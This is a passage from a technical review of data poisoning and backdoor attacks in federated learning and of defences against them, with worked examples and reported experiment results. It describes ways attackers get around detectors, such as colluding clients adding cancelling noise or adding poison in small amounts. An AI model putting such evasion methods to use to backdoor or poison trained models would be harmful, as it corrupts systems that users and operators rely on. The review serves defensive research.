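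This supports the idea that a backdoor may need only a small change to the parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which is an unsolved problem. But the theorem shows only that a backdoored model exists nearby, not that ordinary training on mislabelled data would lead to it.

### Looking only at the attacked class

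Tolpegin and colleagues developed a detection method for class flipping that avoids the problem of small differences getting lost among millions of parameters. To check for an attack on dogs, the server does the following:

1. It subtracts the shared model from each client's new parameters to get the client's update.
2. It keeps only the part of the update that belongs to the "dog" output in the last layer.
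3. It collects these parts over many rounds and rescales them so that every parameter has the same average and spread.
4. It reduces them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
5. It plots the results and looks for a separate group.

The server can repeat the procedure for each class, so it doesn't need information about which one is under attack. It also doesn't need any test data.

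Tolpegin and colleagues applied the method to updates from rounds 10 to 200 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with 2, 4, 10 or 20 per cent of clients poisoned. The poisoned and honest updates formed visibly separate groups in every case. At 2 per cent, or one client in 50, about 19 of the 950 or so updates in a plot would have been poisoned. The method could therefore detect the attack on the dog class at a share too small to do measurable harm.

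This is strong evidence against the view that all targeted attacks hide well, but the conditions favoured the defender. Every client held a random share of the same data, so honest clients sent similar updates. The poisoned clients relabelled every picture of the attacked class rather than a few. Tolpegin and colleagues published only plots and did not report how many honest clients an automatic rule would have wrongly excluded.

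An automatic rule must also identify the poisoned group. The smaller group is often assumed to be the poisoned one, but it could equally consist of honest clients with unusual data, such as greyhound owners. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* describes a later system, STDLens, that uses the groups' behaviour over time to tell which is poisoned. Where the two groups overlap, STDLens sets the uncertain updates aside before removing any clients, since discarding a whole group could exclude honest ones.

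### Poisoned clients that resemble each other

Krum and similar rules look for updates that are far from the rest. Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, looks for updates that are suspiciously alike. If an attacker gives several clients the same task, such as turning 1s into 7s, their updates keep pointing in the same direction, while honest clients' updates vary with their data.

The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of totals. The similarity is 1 for two totals that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. A client's weight in the average is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client.

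Suppose two poisoned clients have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.20 to an honest one. FoolsGold gives each poisoned client a weight of 0.05. The honest client would get 0.80, but FoolsGold lowers a client's similarity to any client that has a closer match elsewhere. Here it multiplies 0.20 by 0.20/0.95, which gives about 0.04 and raises the honest client's weight to 0.96. A final step pushes weights towards the extremes, leaving the poisoned clients with 0 and the honest one with 1.

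When FoolsGold was used with ten honest and five poisoned clients, fewer than 1 per cent of the attacked pictures received the attacker's label. This held for both digits and faces, and for every mixture of data from one class per client to an even spread. FoolsGold even withstood 990 poisoned clients against ten honest ones, where any rule that relies on the majority would fail. Multi-Krum did badly when each honest client held one class. The poisoned updates were then closer together than the honest ones, so it discarded honest clients instead.

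FoolsGold seems to work better against outsiders than against insiders. Fung and colleagues found two ways round it, but both require control of the updates, which outsiders don't have. Insiders can add noise to one update and subtract it from another, so that the two look different but have the same sum, although comparing only the most important parameters stops this. They can also hold back harmful updates whenever these become too similar. Outsiders can mix correct and poisoned data, but in tests with 20 to 80 per cent poisoned data this raised the attack's success to 0.3 per cent at most.

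FoolsGold still has serious weaknesses. It performed worst against a single poisoned client, which has no fellow attacker to resemble. On one dataset it wrongly grouped an honest client with the attacker. In another test, a lone client tried to plant a backdoor that labelled marked digits as 7s. The backdoor failed, but overall accuracy fell below 80 per cent because the model largely stopped recognising real 7s. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning (2025)* notes that in some experiments the model failed to train at all under FoolsGold, possibly because it eliminated important honest clients.

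These weaknesses matter when the clients are phones. If 0.1 per cent of clients are poisoned, a round of 50 will rarely include two poisoned phones, and the record of past updates helps little if the server cannot recognise a returning phone. A round of 6,500 would include several poisoned phones, but also many honest ones whose data are similar to one another.

### Clustering and noise

Some older clustering defences always split updates into two groups and remove the smaller, which excludes honest clients when there is no attack. They can also fail when an attacker plants two backdoors through different clients, because the updates carrying one backdoor may be grouped with the honest ones. An outsider could do this by spreading two kinds of mistagged album.

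In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) tried to solve both problems. Their server compares the directions of all updates and looks for one dense group that contains more than half of the clients. It rejects updates from outside this group, shortens the rest to at most the median length, and averages them. It then adds random noise to the average, in proportion to the median length.

Each step deals with a different kind of backdoored update. The grouping removes updates that point in an unusual direction, which often come from clients with a large share of poisoned data. Shortening limits updates that an insider has scaled up. The noise is for updates that are unusual in neither direction nor length, and Nguyen and colleagues count the earlier attack through hijacked household devices among these. They acknowledge that no filter is certain to catch every backdoored update. Their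 proof that enough noise removes a backdoor covers only linear models, and for neural networks they rely on experiments.

The FLAME paper reports that the method removed backdoors with a negligible loss of ordinary accuracy in image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection, and that it needs no assumptions about how data differ between clients. The second claim is doubtful, since a rule that keeps one dense majority may reject anyone outside it. If 30 of the 100 clients in a round are honest users with unusual photographs, FLAME might discard all 30, because it could discard up to 49 clients.

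### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

FLAME has done much worse in later tests. *FedBAP* (2025) tested it with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and split the classes unevenly among all 100. Backdoors succeeded between 71 and 100 per cent of the time in seven of nine tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 1 per cent or less in the other two. The paper proposes a competing defence, so its authors had an interest in finding weaknesses in older ones.

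*BackDFL* (2026) is a broader comparison, but it covers networks in which clients exchange models without a central server. Backdoors succeeded against FLAME 34.1 per cent of the time, averaged over all attacks and datasets, yet FLAME was still one of the two most consistent defences. The next table shows FLAME's results against A3FL and IBA, two attacks that use the model to optimise the attacker's mark.

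| Attack on FLAME | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | Traffic signs, similar data | Traffic signs, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 40.0% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 36.4% |
| IBA | 87.4% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 67.9% |

Uneven data across clients made the FLAME defense far less effective on traffic signs. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, where FLAME failed even when clients held similar data, so uneven data only partly explains the failures. An ordinary outsider could not tune a mark to a model they cannot see, so these figures probably overstate how often a simple mark would get past FLAME.

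*FL-PBM* (2026) also tested backdoors in traffic-sign recognition, with uneven data and two other existing defences, LPSF and RDFL. In the early rounds on one dataset, the attack succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time with plain averaging. LPSF reduced this to 65 per cent and kept ordinary accuracy at 89 per cent. RDFL reduced it to about 40 per cent, but the model classified only 23 per cent of normal signs correctly. This paper also proposes its own defence.

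Label flipping is the clearest case of an attack that an outsider could carry out, and using a detector against it may be worse than using none. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports that, on network intrusion data that differed greatly between clients, label flipping succeeded 1.85 per cent of the time under plain averaging but 100 per cent against FL-Defender, a method designed to stop targeted attacks, including this one. A result this extreme needs independent confirmation, especially since the paper promotes a rival method and one of its figures shows synthetic training curves based on the final accuracies. But it agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that robust rules can do more harm than good when clients' data have little in common.

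*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* recommends filtering more cautiously the more clients' data differ. When the differences are large, the operator may also need a trusted set of examples. For label flipping, the review recommends relying on such a set only if it resembles the data the model will receive in use. For a backdoor on rare inputs, the operator would need examples of those inputs.

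### Which targeted attacks stay hidden

Whether an attack is hard to spot depends on the attack and on what the operator can see. The table applies to an operator who can see individual updates and has a labelled test set.

| Outsider's attack | Test of the finished model | Comparing updates, similar data | Comparing updates, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a whole class on some clients | Works if results are broken down by class | Works well in experiments | Unreliable |
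| Adding a mark on some clients | Fails unless the test includes the mark | Mixed results | Often fails |
| Mislabelling rare inputs on some clients | Fails unless the test includes such inputs | Can work, but also rejects honest clients with similar inputs | Hard to tell from honest rarity |
| Putting a little poison on every client | Depends on whether the test includes the affected inputs | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |

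Class flipping is the easiest of these attacks to detect, but it also has the clearest evidence of harm among data-only targeted attacks. Rare-input backdoors are much harder to find, but they affect fewer people. Poison in a shared source has wide reach and produces ordinary-looking updates, so it is the most worrying case for organisations that train language models on public text.

An operator who uses secure aggregation cannot compare individual updates, which rules out the last two columns. In a phone app that uses it, any backdoor strong enough to survive averaging is likely to go unnoticed until someone uses the backdoor. Hospitals and banks can at least ask a partner to check its records. But with only three or four institutions, an unusual update may reflect differences in their patients or customers rather than an attack.

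## Defences that use the honest client software

An outsider cannot change the program on a poisoned phone, so the operator can build checks into that program and rely on them to run, whereas an insider could switch them off. The program also has access to the photographs and their tags, which the server never receives.

### A cap on each client's data

The simplest check limits how many examples a client trains on. With a limit of 300, a phone that holds 30,000 mistagged photographs picks 300 of them at random, takes no more training steps than any other phone with 300, and reports a count of 300 to the server. The limit therefore restricts both the length of the update and its weight in the average.

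It matters most where the server weights clients by dataset size. The table repeats the earlier calculation, in which each poisoned client holds 100 times as much data as an honest one, and adds a cap at twice the honest amount.

| Compromised share of clients | Poisoned share of all data, no cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 18% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend a cap on dataset size as a highly effective defence against indiscriminate data poisoning, but their evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments that varied the size of the poisoned dataset, and they did not train a model with a cap. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, losses were negligible even at 1,000 times the average size with up to 1 per cent of clients poisoned, so a cap at 100 times the average could have prevented little. The case for a cap is stronger under weighting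 by dataset size, which their experiments probably did not use.

They also suggest requiring a minimum amount of data per client, because plain averaging withstood all their data poisoning attacks when honest clients held moderately large datasets. However, they saw no clear trend when they varied the size of those datasets.

A cap makes the operator lose some honest data, and the heaviest users may be the only ones with many examples of greyhounds. It also does little against backdoors, which can work with a modest number of poisoned examples.

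### Clipping on the device

The phone can also apply norm bounding itself, by shortening any update that exceeds a limit. This works under secure aggregation because the phone shortens the update before masking it. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) reject such self-regulation as unworkable, but they have insiders in mind, and an outsider's phone still runs the honest software, which will shorten updates as instructed.

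The limit should be close to the length of a typical honest update, which shrinks as the model improves, so a limit fixed at the start would become too loose. Lycklama and colleagues have each client report the length of its update, and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. For handwritten digits, this produced limits between 0.24 and 0.86, and training took no longer than without a limit. A fixed limit of 0.1 slowed training because honest clients had to shorten their updates so much.

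Their experiments also tested a limit against targeted attacks. They used digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, with 40 per round. One client in every round belonged to the attacker. Some attacks targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, and others targeted rare ones, such as European-style 7s or Southwest Airlines planes.

With the median-based limit, backdoors on common inputs succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time throughout training. Backdoors on rare inputs reached a 50 per cent success rate after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Adding a small pattern of pixels to common inputs made them behave like rare ones, and the attack then worked on them too.

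The attackers in these tests were insiders, but Lycklama and colleagues also ran versions of the attacks that used only mislabelled data. Under the same limit, these versions had at least about half the insiders' success rate on rare inputs and 60 per cent of it on common ones. Clipping therefore removes much of insiders' advantage over outsiders, but outsiders can still do most of what they could before.

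Lycklama and colleagues find this acceptable because an attacker would need more than 1 per cent of all clients to take part so persistently. One client in 30 is 3.3 per cent of each round, far above the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. A widely shared source of bad data could still reach that level even if the attacker didn't control any phones.

### Screening examples on the device

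A phone can examine each example separately, whereas the server receives at most one update per client. Suppose the shared model gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.9 of being a dog. The error, again measured by the negative logarithm, is 0.11 if the tag is "dog" and 2.30 if it is "cat". If 2 per cent of a phone's tags are wrong, its update can look ordinary to the server, but the phone can detect that those tags have errors about 22 times as large as the rest. The program could skip every example with an error above 2.

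It would also skip the greyhound that the model misclassifies as a cat, since a correct tag with a probability of 0.1 also has an error of 2.30. The model would then never learn from the pictures it most needs. However, the phone, unlike the server, can show the picture to its owner and ask whether the tag is right. This might catch wrong tags in an imported album, but not an owner who mistags pictures on purpose.

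Screening depends on the quality of the model used for it. Early in training, when the model gives every picture a probability of about 0.5, right and wrong tags produce the same error. Later, if the model has learned a backdoor, marked pictures with the attacker's label have small errors and pass. The gateways in the attack on DÏoT already screened traffic with the current model, and the attacker evaded this screening by adding malware traffic in small amounts.

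Clean-label poisoning avoids suspicious labels. In the version P V and colleagues describe, the attacker slightly alters a picture so that the network's internal response to it resembles its response to a different one. Neither the owner nor a check of the labels would find anything wrong. P V and colleagues consider such attacks unfeasible when clients' data differ greatly. An outsider would also need a stand-in for the shared model to work out the alteration.

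### Inspecting records in a hospital or bank

An institution's own staff can inspect its data without showing them to outsiders. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not include such inspection in their experiments, and they leave open what happens if institutions remove mislabelled records and the attacker switches to clean-label poisoning.

If 1 per cent of an institution's records have wrong labels, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent. Inspecting a sample of this size should therefore catch widespread mislabelling, but is likely to miss a backdoor that affects a few unusual patients. The institution could instead concentrate on records where the current model makes large errors, which combines inspection with the screening described above.

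The main drawback is the time experts spend rereading scans or reviewing loans again. Someone other than the person who entered the label should do the review, because an employee who falsifies records would also approve them.

### What a proof of correct training leaves open

Hardware attestation lets a chip sign a statement about which program ran on a device. A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics alone to convince the server that a claim about secret data is true without revealing the data. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), clients can use such proofs to show that an update is not too long or that they carried out a training step correctly. Designers keep to simple claims because complicated ones take clients too long to prove.

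A proof of correct training shows only that the update came from running the honest program on some dataset. An update from an outsider's phone meets this condition by definition, and the proof would still be valid if every dog in the dataset were labelled "cat".

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) point out that handing over the whole dataset along with the proof would still not show whether the labels were honest. They recommend that developers train only on cryptographically signed data, so that each example comes from a known source, but they warn that real users also have reasons to mislead. Signatures help against fake accounts and let the operator trace bad data to its source, but they do not ensure that the labels are correct.

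Attestation is still useful because it limits an attacker to changing data. An operator who can verify that a phone runs the genuine app can also rely on the app's cap, clipping and screening.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* addresses dishonesty by the server. Each client publishes a commitment, a sealed version of its update that it cannot change later. The server then proves that it compared the updates' directions, excluded any that fell below a set similarity and averaged the rest as announced. Accuracy fell by less than 4 per cent on average in attacks by insiders, and the proofs took minutes. The server still has to see every update unencrypted, so the method does not work with secure aggregation. The proofs show that the server applied its filter correctly, but not that the filter caught the poisoned clients.

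### Proofs of bounded updates under secure aggregation

If an attacker planted a word on some phones in the keyboard example of Bonawitz and colleagues, secure aggregation would let the server learn that at least one phone had sent the word, but not which ones.

RoFL restores a small part of the server's view. Each client commits to every number $x$ in its update by sending

$$C(x, r) = g^x h^r$$

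where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a secret random number that hides $x$. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, because the exponents add up. The server can therefore combine all the commitments without opening any of them. Each client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its numbers stay within the limit, and the server discards updates whose proof fails.

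A limit on the total length is not enough by itself, because cryptographic arithmetic wraps round to 0 at some large number, like a clock. If it wrapped at 100, a client could send a parameter of 10 and pass a check on the sum of squares, because 10 squared would count as 0. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each parameter is small.

Lycklama and colleagues timed training rounds with 48 clients and a limit on each parameter. In a faster version, the server selects parameters at random after the clients have committed to their updates, and the clients prove only that those parameters are within the limit.

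| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | Proofs for all parameters | Proofs for a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, small model | 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, larger model | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s (extrapolated) | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s (extrapolated) | 1,114 s |

Both versions lowered accuracy by at most one point, but clients had to send about 25 times as much data. Sampling cannot replace a full check of the total length, because a single oversized parameter could exploit the wrap-around.

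*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check each other's updates. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into shares and sends some to every other client. A small group of clients learns nothing from its shares, but the clients together can verify the proof. EIFFeL can apply any check that can be written as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, as long as fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. A round with 100 clients and a model of only 1,000 parameters took 2.4 seconds, and the time grows with the square of the number of clients.

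Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, found that EIFFeL needed 161 seconds for the proofs on a model of 10,000 parameters, compared with 7.6 seconds for the training itself. Their own system, RiseFL, estimates the length of an update instead of checking every parameter. If $a$ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then

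$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a \cdot \Delta)^2\right] = \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

so a moderate number of such products reveals roughly how long the update is. An update slightly over the limit may pass, but a very long one almost never will. This made the clients' work up to 53 times faster than in RoFL and 164 times faster than in EIFFeL.

A more recent system, *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), needs three exchanges of messages per aggregation, where a comparable earlier system needs 9 to 13. Fewer exchanges give phones fewer chances to drop out. On a laptop-class processor, a client spends about 1 second on proofs for a model of 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for 16,000. Ma and colleagues regard large language models as out of scope.

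All these systems guarantee only that an update meets a stated condition. In Armadillo, malicious clients can still misreport their inputs within the permitted range. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees check each user's gradient against a condition such as a length limit, and a correct gradient is defined as one that passes. The paper treats malformed data as a source of invalid gradients, but a phone with a few mistagged dog photos still produces a valid one.

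If an operator is concerned only about outsiders, the proofs add no protection beyond clipping on the device, which enforces the same limit with almost no overhead.

### Checks that need trusted data

Length limits ignore the direction of an update. FLTrust, a well-known aggregation rule, judges direction by comparison with an update that the server computes itself on a small set of examples it trusts. If $\Delta_0$ is the server's update, client $i$ receives the weight

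$$s_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr)$$

The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own update and takes a weighted average, giving zero weight to updates that point away from the server's.

Take the three phones from the first example, with B's dogs tagged as cats, and suppose the server's own update is (+0.10, 0.00).

| Phone | Update | Weight | Rescaled update |
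|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.20, −0.10) | 0.89 | (+0.089, −0.045) |
| B | (−0.10, 0.00) | 0 | (−0.100, 0.000) |
| C | (+0.05, −0.05) | 0.71 | (+0.071, −0.071) |

The result is (+0.081, −0.056), whereas the ordinary weighted average was (+0.02, −0.04).

FLTrust would treat an honest phone the same way as B if the phone's greyhound pictures pulled the model in a direction that the trusted examples did not. It may also accept a backdoored update unless the trusted set happens to include the inputs under attack, because an update computed from mostly ordinary pictures and a few poisoned ones can point in much the same direction as the server's.

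The rule normally requires the server to see individual updates. Zhu and colleagues expect that RiseFL could be extended to check the direction of updates, which would allow a similar rule under secure aggregation. Against outsiders, there is again a method that takes less computation. The server could send its own update to the phones, and each phone could calculate its weight and rescale its update before masking it. The server would then need only the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the weights.

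Honest clients can also supply the test data. When the operator tests a new model on phones before a release, each phone can count the model's right and wrong answers for each class, and secure aggregation can add up the counts. Poisoned phones will report false errors, but there are usually too few to change the totals much. If a sound model recognises 90 per cent of dogs and 1 per cent of phones have every dog mistagged, measured recall drops by about a point, so a real loss of 6 points would still be visible.

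Attacks on rare inputs, such as greyhounds in racing jackets, are harder to detect because these inputs have no class of their own. A phone could compare the new model with the previous one on its own pictures and report only whether accuracy has fallen sharply. A cluster of such reports would be a warning even if average accuracy had not changed. However, reports from small groups raise privacy concerns, and no phone would report a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the users' photographs.

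### Certified bounds

Some defences guarantee that poisoning below a certain level cannot change the model's answer to a given input. One approach trains many separate models on different groups of clients and combines their answers by vote. Suppose 1,000 phones form 20 separate groups of 50, and 15 of the 20 models label a picture "dog" while 5 label it "cat". A poisoned phone can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can move at most one vote from "dog" to "cat". Four poisoned phones could at worst narrow the vote to 11 to 9, so the answer would still be "dog" whatever data they held.

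The guarantee covers an absolute number of poisoned clients rather than a percentage. If a million phones took part and 0.1 per cent were poisoned, the operator would have to allow for 1,000 poisoned phones. That would require a winning margin of more than 2,000 votes, and therefore more than 2,000 models. The guarantee would also fail if bad data reached every group.

CRFL, a defence against backdoors, trains a single model. During training, the server limits the size of the model's parameters and adds random noise to them. It then makes many noisy copies of the model and takes their majority answer. CRFL's guarantee applies only if the attacker's changes are small enough.

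Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the cost in accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and no attack.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Voting by groups | 74.2% |
| CRFL | 64.1% |

In the same study, data poisoning at the highest share the study considered realistic lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, so giving up 12 or 22 points to prevent it would make little sense. Targeted attacks might justify a larger loss, since overall accuracy does not capture their harm, but few operators of a photo app would accept losing this much. The figures date from 2021, and newer certified methods may lose less accuracy.

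### Removing poison after discovery

If an operator learns that an album is mistagged, an app update can make every phone skip it. This may be enough against class flipping, because the models that Tolpegin and colleagues tested recovered once poisoning stopped. Backdoors on rare inputs last longer. When Lycklama and colleagues let an insider plant one in a single round, it was still present at least 200 rounds later on the digit dataset, whereas a backdoor on common inputs had almost vanished after a few rounds.

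Subtracting the bad update afterwards does not restore the model, because phones have already computed later updates from the poisoned version. In the three-phone example, the first parameter moves to 1.02 with phone B and would have moved to 1.071 without it. Suppose honest phones add 0.07 in the next round, rather than the 0.04 they would have added to a clean model, because the poisoned model has more to catch up on. The parameter is now 1.09 and would have been 1.111 without B. Adding back the 0.051 lost to B's update would raise it to 1.141, which is too high.

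The exact remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning and retrain it without the bad data. RoFL does this on a small scale. It checks each round's proofs during the next round and goes back a round if a proof fails, but poisoned data may go unnoticed for much longer than that. Four cancer centres could correct their records and repeat the training. This would be harder for the Japanese Gboard model, which took 38 days to train, and under secure aggregation the server has no record of what each phone sent.

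A less demanding remedy is to continue training on correctly labelled examples of the affected inputs. These examples train the model towards the correct labels, an influence that was missing when the attacker planted the backdoor. The operator has to know which inputs are affected and find or make enough examples of them.
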